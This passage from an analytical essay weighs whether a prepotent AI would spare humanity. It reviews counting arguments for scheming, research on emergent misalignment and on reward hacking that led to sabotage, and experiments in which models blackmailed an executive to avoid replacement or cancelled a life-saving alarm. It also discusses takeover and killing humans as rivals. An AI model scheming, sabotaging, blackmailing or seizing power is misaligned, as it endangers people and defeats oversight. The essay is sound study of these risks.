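This comes to 0.67 if c is one half and 0.9 if c is 1. Dependence can also lower the chance of survival. If no two conditions ever failed together, the eight risks would add up to 80%, leaving a 20% chance. So eight risks of 10% each are compatible with any chance of survival between 20% and 90%.

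If industry keeps expanding, the true figure is probably nearer the top of that range, because most of the conditions would fail only after farmland loss or overheating had become deadly. If growth stops before that point, the later thresholds make no difference.

The assumed 0.9 matters even more than the correlation. If each condition holds with probability 0.99, the chance that all eight hold is at least 92%, however the failures depend on one another. If each holds with probability 0.5 and they are independent, the chance is 0.4%. Choosing between these figures requires knowing what the AI is doing and why. Critch and Krueger similarly write that, in statistical terms, the question is which distribution the prepotent AI comes from, and that this distribution depends on how much effort people put into safety. The question is then about AIs and their goals rather than states of the Earth.

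### Ranking the final states

Suppose a goal is a ranking of M possible final states of the Earth, and that people could live in m of them. If every ranking is equally likely, each state has the same chance of ranking first, so the probability that people could live in the AI's top-ranked state is m/M. If people could live in 10 of 1,000 states, that probability is 1%.

That is the chance of survival only if the AI can reach whichever state it likes best. Suppose a weaker AI with the same random goals can reach only 20 of the 1,000 states. These 20 are close to how the Earth is now, so they include 8 of the 10 survivable states. The AI's favourite of these is survivable with probability 8/20, or 40%. The difference comes entirely from the AI's lack of power.

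A harder problem is how to count the states. Someone might distinguish three final states: an Earth covered in solar panels, one covered in mines, and one with farms and people. The formula gives a one-third chance of survival. Someone who distinguishes only "people" from "no people" gets one half. Someone who splits the farming state into eight, one for each language the farmers might speak, gets 80%, because eight of the ten states are now survivable. All three have the same Earth and the same AI in mind and differ only in how they describe the possibilities.

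*Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) illustrates the problem with Bertrand's paradox, an old puzzle in probability theory. It asks how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle drawn inside the circle. If you choose the chord's two endpoints at random, the answer is 1/3. If you choose a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at right angles to the radius, the answer is 1/2. If you choose the chord's midpoint at random from the whole disc, the answer is 1/4. A "random" chord has no definite meaning until someone specifies how to choose it, and the essay argues that the same is true of a "random" goal.

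One commenter replied that this only moves the problem up a level. There may be many ways to define the space of goals, but friendly goals take up a tiny part of almost all of these spaces unless somebody builds in very specific information. The essay's author answered that only a tiny fraction of the sets of DNA that could produce a creature at least as intelligent as a mouse would produce one with legs, yet natural selection has produced legs repeatedly. Nobody knows how hard it is to create a selection process that reliably produces AIs that do not kill people.

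The commenter's point is a good reply to anyone who thinks ignorance justifies a 50% chance. Human survival is a specific requirement, and a measure defined without reference to people will rarely give it much weight. But developers train AI on an enormous amount of human writing and then reward the answers people prefer, so training supplies a great deal of very specific information about people. We can't determine by counting whether it is the right information.

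### Giving simpler goals more weight

One possible measure gives simpler goals more weight. Suppose a string of n bits determines an AI's goal, and one goal requires specific values for L of those bits. The remaining n − L bits can be anything, so 2^(n−L) of the 2^n strings produce that goal, a share of 2^(−L). Each extra bit a goal requires halves its share, so counting every string equally favours simpler goals, which require fewer bits.

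One possible goal is to make as much aluminium as possible. Another is the same goal plus a requirement to keep the Earth fit for people. If the requirement takes k extra bits to specify, the goal without it is 2^k times as likely. If these are the only two possibilities, the safer goal has an 11% chance when k is 3 and about 0.1% when k is 10. The size of k depends on what the system already understands. Spelling out the conditions for human life to a system with no concept of a human would take many bits. A language model already has the concept, so its goal only has to refer to it.

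In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimates that this would take very few extra parameters. Even if a model had 2⁵⁰ concepts, about a million billion, 50 bits would be enough to pick out any one of them. At one parameter per bit, that is 50 parameters out of perhaps a trillion. Carlsmith doubts that saving so few parameters would have much effect on which goals training produces. Under the halving rule, however, 50 extra bits would make the safer goal about 10¹⁵ times less likely. The two estimates differ because they rest on different assumptions about how strongly training favours simplicity, which nobody has measured for goals.

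Training also provides evidence that can outweigh the initial handicap. If each of ten independent examples doubles the odds of the safer goal, they cancel a handicap of ten bits. But this works only with examples in which the two goals lead to different behaviour. If an AI learned to run a smelter and never had the chance to hurt anyone, its training would not favour either goal. The examples also would not distinguish the goals if the AI behaved well in all of them because it knew people were checking.

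### The counting argument for scheming

Carlsmith's report is about that last possibility. He uses "schemer" to mean an AI that performs well in training as part of a plan to get power later. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible over all time might scheme, and so might one that wants staples or happiness. An AI that performs well without scheming needs a goal fairly close to what its training rewards. In this sense, many more goals are compatible with scheming than with performing well without it. The conclusion of the "strict" counting argument is that training will therefore probably produce a schemer.

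Carlsmith does not rely mainly on this version, because training might favour one kind of AI over another. In his analogy, Bob may have ten Chinese restaurants nearby for every Mexican one, but he will still go to the Mexican one if he prefers the food. Carlsmith gives more weight to a "hazy" counting argument. There seem to be many ways for a model to end up scheming and still get high reward, so the possibility deserves serious consideration unless someone can explain why training would avoid it. He admits that this argument is not especially principled. As a point against scheming, he notes that a schemer has to do extra work, such as repeatedly checking whether it could get away with a takeover.

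The best-known criticism of both versions is *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), by Belrose and Pope. They show that the same reasoning would predict that neural networks cannot learn to add. There are 100 million pairs of whole numbers below 10,000, and the network in an experiment they cite was trained on only 992 of them. A function that adds those 992 pairs correctly can give any of 19,999 answers for each of the others. The number of such functions has about 430 million digits, and only one of them adds every pair correctly. If training picked one at random, the network would almost certainly fail on new sums, but networks do learn to add.

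Bad networks are also not hard to find. Belrose and Pope describe an experiment in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues searched for networks that did well in training and badly afterwards, and found many close to the one that ordinary training produced. These networks scored nearly 100% on the training examples but less than 53% on new ones, where guessing would score 50%. The ordinary network scored 98.5% on new examples.

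This defeats any argument that gives every possible function equal weight, but not arguments that use other measures. Commenters on the essay replied that one should count settings of a network's parameters instead of functions, because many more settings produce a simple function than a complicated one. Carlsmith discusses supporting research by Chris Mingard and collaborators, who found that in at least some cases training gives roughly the same results as drawing networks at random from the starting distribution until one performs well enough. Counting parameter settings correctly predicts that networks generalise. In principle it would also predict which goals they acquire, but nobody knows how to do the count for a goal.

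Belrose and Pope also deny that an AI has a separate "goal slot" that training might fill with almost anything. They think an AI learns many habits of behaviour, and that a goal is just a convenient way for people to describe those habits. They imagine a hospital system that generates many plans for an operation and chooses the one that a classifier rates least likely to lead to a malpractice suit. If it searched through enough plans, it might tell the staff to keep cleaning the operating theatre and never operate. They argue that even a very thorough search for a simple objective would not lead to a plot to take over the hospital. That seems right, but the patient would still not get the operation, and the human fragility argument is about this kind of harm, which can happen without a plot.

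For the same reason, their conclusion that the chance of spontaneous scheming is perhaps 0.1% or less would not refute premise 4 even if it were correct. An industrial AI that always chose the cheapest way to refine metal might be doing exactly what its training had rewarded, without scheming. Their broader point about generalisation is a stronger objection to the premise, since an AI that learned in training to respect people's safety might also do so elsewhere.

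A commenter on the essay brought up an experiment by Langosco and colleagues that offers some support for both sides. The researchers trained an AI to collect a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the AI learned to go right whether or not the coin was there. When they put the coin somewhere else in a couple of per cent of the training games, the AI learned to look for the coin. A small amount of varied training was enough, but only because the researchers knew what to vary. Developers can't use the same method to train an AI on what to do once it has taken over the Earth, because they can't let it take over during training.

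### How close to human values is close enough

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace argues that an AI's values do not have to match anyone's exactly. People disagree with one another, and even one person might reach different conclusions after thinking for longer, so a range of values is acceptable. Training might give an AI values that differ from those its developers intended, but the values could still be acceptable if the difference is small enough. The acceptable range is wider for the human fragility argument, because survival requires much less than a good future does.

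Grace suspects that d may be small. Leaving out one important value could make a future terrible, but she thinks this is the kind of mistake people make when they write down values from memory. A child drawing a face from memory may forget the nose, but image generators trained on many photographs almost never do. If AI learned her values as well as it has learned faces, she writes, it might act on them better than she does. She makes an exception for an AI that only pretends to share the values its developers want, because its real values could be almost anything.

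In one sense of "close", her argument is easy to prove. Suppose people give each state s a value U(s), the AI gives it V(s), and the two never differ by more than ε. Let a be the AI's favourite state and b the people's. Then

U(a) ≥ V(a) − ε ≥ V(b) − ε ≥ U(b) − 2ε.

People lose at most 2ε when the AI gets its way, so if ε is small they should hardly mind. But the proof requires the AI's values to be close to people's in every state the AI can bring about, and training can only make them close in the situations it covers. For example, an AI that learns from people's judgements may learn to value what looks good to them. In ordinary cases this is almost the same as what is good, but the two can be completely different once the AI can tamper with the cameras and instruments that people use to judge.

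A more powerful AI is more likely to find such errors because it can compare more plans. Suppose that one in a million of the plans open to an AI is a disaster that it mistakenly rates above every other plan. An AI that compares ten plans has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding one. An AI with the same values that compares ten million plans is almost certain to find at least one, and will choose it. The comparison with faces has the same weakness. A system that generates typical faces does so very reliably, but searching for the image that a face detector rates most highly can produce something that is not a face.

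Grace also points out that incentives make many people with bad values behave acceptably, so the range of values that people can live with is wider than the range they share. She expects this difference to shrink as AIs become more capable. It might disappear with a prepotent AI, since nobody could effectively punish the AI or influence it by withdrawing their cooperation.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares take the opposite view from Grace in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that present methods will give AIs a tangle of strange drives that happened to earn rewards in training, and that a superintelligence with such drives would remake the world in ways people would find worthless. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* objects that they argue largely by metaphor and offer no theory that data could refute. But part of their argument has a definite structure, similar to that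 of the argument from many conditions. They say a large mixture of preferences will probably include at least one that no amount of resources can satisfy. If an AI had 20 independent drives, each with a 10% chance of being open-ended, the chance of at least one would be 88%. By the same arithmetic, a large mixture is more likely to include some concern for people.

In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), written shortly before he joined the AI company Anthropic, Carlsmith questions both steps. An AI's motives might be strange without being numerous, and a single open-ended drive need not outweigh all the others. He grants that AIs may well have alien motives and that a world optimised for slightly wrong values could be worthless. But he thinks developers should aim for something easier, an AI that follows instructions and refuses certain kinds of action, whatever it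 thinks of the long-term results. Image classifiers make mistakes that no human would but are still reliable enough to be useful, and an AI with an inhuman aversion to seizing power might be safe in the same way.

That is a serious reply to premise 4, because it greatly enlarges the target developers have to hit. It applies less well to a prepotent AI. Carlsmith wants an AI to behave safely in the situations it will actually face, but he relies partly on people limiting what it can do, and they could not limit a prepotent AI. He is most hopeful about AIs of intermediate ability that could help with safety research, and he calls it extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human AIs with strange drives to refuse power.

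### Experiments on trained models

In everyday use, language models mostly show the values their developers wanted. For *Values in the Wild* (2025), researchers at Anthropic used an AI system to sort through 700,000 of people's conversations with Claude. They identified 3,307 different values in Claude's answers, and helpfulness, professionalism and transparency were among the most common. That result would be surprising if Claude's goals had been drawn evenly from all possible goals. But the study covers only how Claude talks to people who mostly want help, so it doesn't show what Claude would do with more power.

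In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues gave models many pairs of outcomes from a list of 500 and asked which they preferred. More capable models made choices that fitted a single consistent ranking more closely. Some of the rankings were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, which its developers presumably never intended. But a forced choice can create a preference where a model would otherwise call two lives equal, and a model that ranks lives unequally still gives them weight, so it is not indifferent to them.

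Other experiments show that good behaviour can break down quickly. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues gave GPT-4o extra training on 6,000 examples of answers that contained insecure code and did not mention the security flaws. They then asked it eight open questions unrelated to code. It gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, including statements that AIs should enslave humans, whereas the original model gave none. The effect disappeared when the training examples contained the same flawed code but the user had asked for it for a security class. A later version of the study, published in *Nature* in January 2026, reports rates of up to 50% in newer models.

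*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, reports a similar result in a more realistic setting. The researchers let a model learn to cheat on programming tasks of the kind Anthropic uses in training. When they later asked it to work on code for safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting removed most of the wider misbehaviour, even though the model still cheated.

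These two experiments are evidence against the hope that good behaviour in training simply carries over, but they do not support the view that models end up with random goals either. The models seem to have moved from one recognisably human character to another, depending on what the training implied about the sort of assistant that would behave this way. Carlsmith similarly observed that, in the misbehaviour known by late 2025, models had deceived people and resisted shutdown mostly for reasons a person could understand, such as finishing a task or preserving their harmlessness. He had yet to see a worrying case of an AI going rogue for an alien long-term goal, though he warned that this could change fast. He also complained that people who treat every failure as evidence that alignment is hard seldom treat successes as evidence that it is easy.

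Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) is the experiment closest to the human fragility argument, because it put a human life in the way of the model's goal. The researchers gave 16 models from several companies control of a fictional firm's email. In one scenario, the emails showed that an executive planned to replace the model and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed him in 96% of runs. In a more contrived scenario, the executive was trapped in a server room without enough oxygen, and the model could cancel the alarm that would save him. Most of the models cancelled it in at least some runs.

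It is unclear how well the results predict real behaviour. When the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test, it used blackmail in 55% of the runs where it concluded the situation was real and 6.5% of those where it suspected a test. Good behaviour in a test may therefore overstate how safe a model is. The scenarios also left the models few other ways to reach their goals, so the high rates are a poor guide to how often blackmail would happen in ordinary work.

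No experiment so far has involved a model that people were unable to stop. Carlsmith calls situations in which an AI has a real chance to go rogue "dangerous inputs", and in *Giving AIs safe motivations* he treats the step from safe inputs to dangerous ones as a separate scientific problem. More testing on safe inputs does not solve it. Passing 10,000 independent tests without failing would show, with 95% confidence, that a model fails less than about 0.03% of the time in situations like those tested. But a prepotent AI would be in a situation unlike any of them, and nobody could retrain it if it failed there.

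## Whether an AI would spare humans it did not set out to protect

According to the human fragility argument, a prepotent AI would make the Earth unsurvivable for humans unless its goals specifically protect them. But people might survive even without such goals. The AI might care about them very slightly, find them useful, worry about how other powerful agents would judge it, or have better places than Earth to get its energy. How much these reasons matter depends on what share of its resources the AI would give up, or how much it would be delayed, by keeping the Earth fit for humans.

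### Fuel and sunlight

Soares (2023), in *But why would the AI kill us?*, gave several reasons why an AI with no concern for people would destroy them. The first was that living things can be burned for energy. He recalled, without checking, that burning everything alive on a square metre would give about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight there. This is roughly right for land. All the living things on Earth contain about 550 billion tonnes of carbon, mostly in land plants, and burning them would release about 2 × 10²² joules. That is about seven times the energy in a day's sunlight on all the Earth's land, but the Sun as a whole gives off that much in about 50 microseconds.

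Soares replied that the AI would not have to choose between the two. An indifferent AI would burn the biosphere if doing so yielded more energy than it took, however much energy the AI already had. It could also kill people without using anything on Earth, because the Earth would freeze if the AI surrounded the Sun with solar collectors (a Dyson sphere).

After some readers took the post as a general prediction of extinction, Soares added a note saying that it was only about a truly indifferent AI. He agreed that predicting extinction would also require an argument that AIs will not care about people at all.

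### The price of a livable Earth

The main reply came from Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment, in a comment under the post. He wanted Soares to quantify the AI's motive for killing humans. Christiano guessed that killing them would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth more resources. He thought keeping the Earth livable would also delay the AI, but by something closer to a month than a year. He put the chance of billions of people dying if AIs took over closer to 50% than 99%. Carl Shulman agreed with nearly all of Christiano's comment.

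Christiano thought people were much more likely to die from a climate ruined by fast-growing industry than from a Dyson sphere. This is close to how people would die according to the human fragility argument, so his estimate of the delay matters more here than his estimate of the resources.

An AI could lose almost nothing or almost everything from a month's delay, depending on what it wants and how fast it is growing. The following figures are illustrative arithmetic.

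| What the AI wants | Loss from a month's delay |
| --- | --- |
| As much as possible over the next ten billion years, with every year counting equally | About 1 part in 120 billion |
| As much as possible, with each year counting 5% less than the one before | 0.4% |
| The largest possible industry on a fixed date, when industry doubles every year | 6% |
| The largest possible industry on a fixed date, when industry doubles every week | 95% |

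The loss in the first row falls within Christiano's range of a billionth to a trillionth, so his argument fits an extremely patient AI with the whole universe to expand into. He recognised that impatience would change the answer, and listed it among the reasons an AI might kill people. An AI in a close race with a rival could lose everything by finishing a month late.

The figure of a month is only a guess. An automated industry could grow several hundredfold before its waste heat endangered people. An AI that moved its later growth into space by then might lose no time, but one that could not leave the Earth would have to stop growing permanently and would lose far more than a month.

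### Half a billionth of the Sun

If an AI did surround the Sun, sparing the Earth would mean leaving a gap for its sunlight. It is fairly easy to calculate how much of the Sun's output this would take. The Sun shines equally in all directions, so at the Earth's distance d its light is spread over a sphere of area 4πd². The Earth blocks a disc of area πR², where R is its radius. Its share of the light is therefore

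πR² / 4πd² = (R/2d)².

With R = 6.4 × 10⁶ metres and d = 1.5 × 10¹¹ metres, this comes to about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, or a little under half a billionth. Collectors close to the Sun would have to leave a wider gap, because the Sun is a disc rather than a point, but those further out could catch most of the light that missed the Earth.

Keeping people alive without the rest of nature would take even less energy. Eight billion people need about 800 gigawatts of food energy, or two parts in 10¹⁵ of the Sun's output. Growing that food under electric lamps would take about one or two parts in 10¹³.

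In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), Yudkowsky accepted that an AI would give up only a tiny fraction of the Sun's energy by leaving Earth its sunlight, but argued that it still would not do so. He compared the AI to Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, who had about $170 billion at the time. The same fraction of Arnault's fortune is $77, and he will not send a stranger $77 just because he can afford it. His whole fortune would buy only about two billion things at $77 each, far fewer than he could choose from, so he would pay for a particular one only if he wanted it.

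Several readers disliked the example. One pointed out that Arnault gives to charity, and put the total at around $100 million, more than a million times the $77 in the example. Another thought he would probably pay $77 to save a harmless alien species from extinction. People would also be asking the AI to let them keep something they already had, which seems more sympathetic than asking for a gift.

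These are reasonable objections to the Arnault comparison, but they don't support an argument that relies only on the size of the solar system. Yudkowsky was answering that argument, and he is right that an AI wouldn't have a reason to spare humans just because doing so would use few of its resources. He added that if developers could make an AI care about people, the solar system would not need to be large, because a small part of the sunlight that already reaches the Earth would be enough to feed everyone.

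Christiano and Yudkowsky therefore disagree less about what an AI with no concern for people would do than about how likely such an AI is. Christiano pointed out that most human societies would spend far more than a trillionth of their income (about $100 a year for the whole world) on protecting nature, treating fictional characters well or respecting gods they doubt exist. He thought that minds with messy preferences would probably care at least slightly about the civilisation that made them, and he did not see how anyone could be confident that they would not care at all.

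### What a small concern for people would buy

Suppose an AI's score is the share of its resources that it spends on its main project, plus a bonus w if humans survive. Let c be the cost of sparing them. The AI scores 1 if it lets them die and 1 − c + w if it spares them, so it spares them whenever

w > c.

If sparing humans only means giving up the Earth's sunlight, a bonus of one billionth is enough for an AI to do it. An AI that cared about the size of its industry on a fixed date, and whose industry doubled every year, would need a bonus of more than 6% to accept a month's delay. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay made the same point with money. An AI might pay a dollar to keep you alive, but if its industry was taking the Earth apart, the air, food and sealed home you would need would cost far more.

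The bonus works so well because it depends only on whether humans survive. The AI might instead value people by number, so that each extra person adds the same small amount to its score. It would then put all its resources into whichever adds more to the score per unit of resources, its main project or supporting people. If the main project adds more, the AI supports nobody. Such an AI can prefer a world with one more happy person, other things being equal, and still let everyone die.

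Diminishing returns change the result again. If the AI maximizes log x + w log y, where x is the resources it uses for its main project, y is the resources it gives people, and w is the weight it places on people, it gives them a fraction w/(1 + w) of its resources. With a weight of one billionth, people would get about a billionth of the total, roughly twice the fraction of the Sun's output that reaches the Earth.

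People would be much worse off if the AI valued something they provide. Suppose it values conversation and can build a machine that talks as well as a person and runs on 50 watts. Keeping one person alive on lamp-grown food takes at least 5,000 watts, enough to run a hundred of these machines, so the AI would choose the machines however much it valued conversation. If it valued conversation more, it would build more machines and need more power, perhaps including the power that people were using.

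If humans supply h units of what the AI values per unit of resources, and the best substitute supplies k, the AI gives humans nothing whenever k is greater than h, however much weight it puts on that value. But nothing can substitute for the people who already exist if the AI cares about their survival.

Much of the disagreement is about whether an AI would care about the survival of existing people or about something that resembles them. Christiano argued that even a tiny preference for people to survive, or to die, would matter more than the resources at stake. Soares thought it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something resembling humans, but he expected it to build an optimised copy of whatever it cared about. He suggested that people who want to preserve nature might also want to end the suffering of wild animals, which would leave nature quite different from how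 it is now. He did not count a future with only optimised copies of humans as one in which the AI had spared us.

Soares also claimed that making an AI care even slightly about people, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable and reflects on its values, is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem. The distinction between the two kinds of concern helps explain why. Halving the resources needed to spare people would not make an AI care about them instead of their approval or conversation, and training that rewards approval gives an AI some reason to find a better source of it. Even so, "almost as hard" seems too strong. To care about the survival of living people, an AI has to care about the right thing, but it does not have to care about everything else that makes a future good. Current language models already have the concept of a living person, although nobody knows whether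 their concern for people would last as they became much more powerful.

A small preference could also harm humans. An AI that disliked people even slightly might kill them when an indifferent one would have let them live. Or an AI might keep people alive in a form that suited its own tastes. One reader complained that people who predict AIs will care a little about humans seldom mention that the result could be worse than death. Under the human fragility argument, that outcome would count as survival.

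Human treatment of other species shows that general concern for them may achieve little. People spend more than $100 billion a year on conservation, around a thousandth of world output, and species still die out as a side effect of farming and building. But most of those species need land that people want for other uses, and few people care about any one of them in particular. Saving one species that an AI specifically cared about might be much easier.

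### Trade and usefulness

Some people expect that humans could earn their survival. They often cite the economist David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, which says that two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at making everything. In Yudkowsky's example, one country takes 6 hours to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns, while a second takes 10 hours for either job. If each country makes 30 hot dogs and 30 buns for itself, the first works 26 hours and the second 50. If the first makes extra buns and trades 30 of them for 15 hot dogs, they get the same food for 25 and 45 hours of work.

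The law of comparative advantage compares trading with leaving each other alone, not with taking the other side's land. It also assumes that the workers will survive whether or not anyone trades with them. To be worth sustaining as a trading partner, a person who needs 5,000 watts to stay alive would have to produce something the AI valued more than what it could produce with that power itself. Yudkowsky thought it would be odd if humans could do this. Horses could still do useful work after cars arrived, but the number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 26 million around 1915 to about 3 million by 1960.

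People would not have to outperform machines if they owned land and power stations and the AI respected their ownership. They could live off their property and trade only when it suited them. But no one could stop a prepotent AI from taking that property. Trade can make people better off once their property rights are secure, but it does not give such an AI a reason to grant them those rights.

An AI might have more reason to keep people alive early on, while it still needed their labour to make and repair its chips. But people would probably lose that protection as the AI became able to run its own industry. Soares compared humans with cows, which people keep largely because they cannot yet turn the same materials into something more useful. He expected cow numbers to collapse if lab-grown meat became good and cheap.

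Scientific curiosity might be a more lasting reason to spare humans. Humans are the only species known to have developed advanced technology, so studying them might help an AI predict what it would find elsewhere in the universe. If sparing people took only half a billionth of the AI's resources, that knowledge would not need to be very valuable to justify it. But a scan or a small colony might teach the AI nearly as much as eight billion people would. A small colony would still prevent extinction, but nearly everyone alive at the time might die.

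### Being judged by other powerful agents

An AI that had conquered the Earth might later meet aliens, or AIs that aliens had built, and want them to trust it. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay argued that the right question was whether Arnault would kill his mother for $77 if he expected other billionaires to find out. In this view, an AI could spare humans using few of its resources, and doing so would show that it does not betray those it no longer needs.

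Even a very small chance of being judged for killing humans could be enough to make an AI spare them. Suppose there is one chance in a million that the AI will meet agents who refuse to deal with any AI that killed its makers, and that it would lose a thousandth of its resources as a result. The expected loss is one billionth of its resources, about twice what it would give up by leaving the Earth its sunlight.

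Christiano suggested that people who survived elsewhere could simulate AIs that wrongly believed they had taken over, and reward the ones that behaved kindly. An AI that thought it might be in such a simulation would have a reason to spare people. He also mentioned evidential cooperation in large worlds, the idea that an agent should give some weight to the values of distant agents who reason as it does, because its own choice is evidence about what they choose.

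Soares said that evidential cooperation had seemed like mumbo-jumbo whenever he looked at it closely, though he had not yet written out his objections. He had argued elsewhere that somebody would still have to give the AI resources in exchange for sparing humans, and that anyone able to do so would have countless other uses for those resources. Friendly aliens might also be satisfied with stored copies of human minds, in which case the AI could scan everyone, kill them and sell the scans later.

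Equally strange considerations could also count against sparing humans. Some unknown agents might dislike humans, or prefer trading partners that waste nothing. Unless an AI had some reason to think that kindness would win more approval than it lost, these possibilities would roughly cancel out. It may have one, since many agents would probably worry about dealing with an AI that had betrayed its makers. But whether this argument works depends on how an AI reasons about agents it has never met, which nobody can currently test.

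### Room in space

People who expect an AI to leave the Earth alone often point out that the Earth holds a very small share of the available resources. Asteroids contain metals, and the Sun gives off about two billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth. The Earth's resources would add little to what an AI had if it already ran a large industry in space.

An AI that could mine the asteroids might still harm people on Earth. Taking the planet apart against its own gravity would require at least 2.2 × 10³² joules, about a week of the Sun's entire output, which an AI with a Dyson sphere could supply if it had a use for the rock. But the AI would first have to reach space, using rockets, power stations and factories on Earth. People are most exposed during that early period, when the AI has the most to gain from quick growth and nowhere else to build. The asteroids' resources protect people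 only if the AI can reach the asteroids before its industry makes Earth uninhabitable.

An AI might have modest needs and go away. Yudkowsky imagined one that escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody. He wrote that OpenAI would call that a failure and build another AI. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) makes the same argument about an AI that leaves the Earth without doing any harm, because the companies would go back to work on an AI they could use. AIs that leave people alone may therefore be common without making anyone safer, since developers would keep building AIs until one stayed.

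Yudkowsky also argued that companies train AIs to be persistent because persistence solves difficult problems. In a 2024 security test, OpenAI's model o1 was supposed to break into a program and find a secret, but a fault in the test had kept the program from starting. The model found another misconfiguration, started a new copy of the program and got the secret from that copy. This shows considerable persistence, but the task had an end, and nothing in the episode suggests that the model had a goal of obtaining unlimited energy.

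### Killing humans as rivals

An AI might also kill people because they were a threat. Soares argued that a civilisation that has built one superintelligence could build another, which might be able to challenge the first. He thought killing everyone would be easier than watching billions of people who were trying to avoid it.

Cheap sunlight does not answer this separate motive, because the AI would be trying to reduce a risk to itself. The earlier model can include this motive. Let m be the share of resources the AI would spend on guarding people, and r the remaining chance that they would cost it everything. The AI spares them if

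w > c + m + r.

Christiano thought that even a moderately advanced AI civilisation could spend much less than a trillionth of its resources and still keep the chance of serious trouble from humans much lower than one in a billion. With m and r at those upper limits and c equal to the Earth's share of sunlight, a bonus of two billionths would be enough. Shulman added that assigning several AI police officers to each person would take few resources compared with keeping that person alive.

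The result is very different for an AI that could only just win. If people had a 1% chance of defeating it even after it took every possible precaution, it would spare them only if it valued their survival at more than 1% of everything it could get. For this reason, Christiano thought that weaker AIs might kill many people during a takeover, either because they had no other reliable way to win or because they carried out threats they had made. An AI with almost no chance of winning would have good reason to cooperate, as Shulman argued in 2010. The most dangerous period may therefore come when an AI is strong enough to attack but too weak to be secure afterwards.

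Conflict between AIs could be even more dangerous for humans, and Christiano considered it the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. A delay of a few days to spare humans would matter little to AIs as a group, but an AI that accepted the delay might lose a war. Soares expected such conflicts to be short because he thought a single AI could gain a decisive lead more easily than Christiano believed.

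How people treat AIs might also affect the risk. Cappelen and colleagues argue that an AI is more likely to turn to violence if people keep replacing it, taking the products of its work and frustrating its goals. Better treatment could reduce the motive to fight while neither side was certain of winning. But it would do little to restrain an indifferent AI that had nothing to fear from people, because such an AI would not have the goal of repaying good treatment.

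### Estimates of how many people would die

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares reject the usual reasons for expecting an AI to keep people around: that it would need them, trade with them, keep them as pets or leave them alone. They answer each by arguing, roughly, that a superintelligence could get more of whatever it wanted by using the same resources differently. This is a strong reply to claims that humans would be useful. But if the AI valued the survival of existing people for its own sake, nothing could substitute for keeping them alive, so the book's case depends on its argument that training would not produce an AI with that value.

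The title also sounds more certain than Soares did in the 2023 discussion. There he said he was not arguing with high confidence against humanity getting a small future on an asteroid or in an alien zoo. He had not thought much about these possibilities, because losing the rest of the universe seemed far more important to him. Shulman objected that most people care more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies. The distinction between losing the universe and being killed matters here too, because humanity could survive the loss of almost everything else.

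Another participant in that discussion estimated a 50% chance that misaligned AIs would kill more than 99% of people if they took over. If they killed that many, he thought there was a two-thirds chance that they would kill everyone, which makes the chance of extinction given a takeover about one in three. He called these numbers extremely rough and later decided that both mass death and extinction were notably less likely.

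Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, by Ryan Greenblatt, concludes that large fractions of humanity would die in a takeover but that extinction is unlikely. Greenblatt describes the notes as low-effort and the topic as very speculative. He also doubts that disagreement about how many would die should much affect what people do now, since someone who expects a takeover to kill 25% of people has nearly as much reason to prevent one as someone who expects it to kill 90%.

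That seems right as practical advice, but the difference still matters for the human fragility argument, which is specifically about extinction. If Greenblatt is right, deploying an unsafe prepotent AI could be the worst disaster in history and the argument's conclusion could still be false. None of these estimates comes from a tested model. They mostly reflect different judgements about whether an AI would care slightly about people, what it would care about, and how hard it would have to fight.

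### *AI Survival Stories* and its critics

Cappelen and colleagues describe four ways humanity might survive AI. Scientific barriers might stop AIs from becoming extremely powerful, or a ban on the research might. If such AIs do appear, their goals might give them no reason to destroy humanity, which the paper calls alignment, or people might reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones, which it calls oversight. Humanity is destroyed only if all four routes fail, so the probability of destruction is the product of the four chances of failure, each estimated assuming the earlier routes have failed. That probability is about 66% if each route has a 10% chance of working, 6% if each has a 50% chance, and 0.01% if each has a 90% chance.

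Cappelen and colleagues' estimates cover extinction, a drastic and long-lasting fall in population, and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices, over a period of a few thousand years. The human fragility argument starts later, when a prepotent AI already exists. By then the first two routes have failed, and oversight is no longer possible because people cannot disable the AI. Survival then depends on the AI's goals, which have a 50%, 90% or 10% chance of failing to protect people in the three examples.

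Cappelen and colleagues say that survival through alignment requires only "AI indifference", meaning that the AI has no goal of destroying humanity, even as a means to something else. Their example is an AI interested only in obscure mathematics. But Bostrom's pi calculator, which is also interested only in mathematics, could kill people by using up the resources they need. Cappelen and colleagues recognise this problem and argue that competition for scarce resources would bring even AIs like these into conflict with humans.

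Svarc replies in *Defending Alignment* that conflict does not entail destruction. Nation-states put their own citizens first and often clash, but this alone does not show that a very powerful state would destroy humanity. Like Thorstad, he also objects that instrumental convergence does not show that an AI would seek enough power to destroy humanity.

Cappelen and colleagues reply that states restrain one another partly by threatening retaliation, which works only when the two sides are not too unequal. People could not deter a vastly more powerful AI. They also stress that they claimed only that 90% confidence in alignment would be unreasonable, not that they had proved alignment would fail. This is a good answer to the comparison with nation-states, but an agent that nobody can deter may still choose not to destroy a weaker one, depending on what it values and what it would have to give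 up to spare it.

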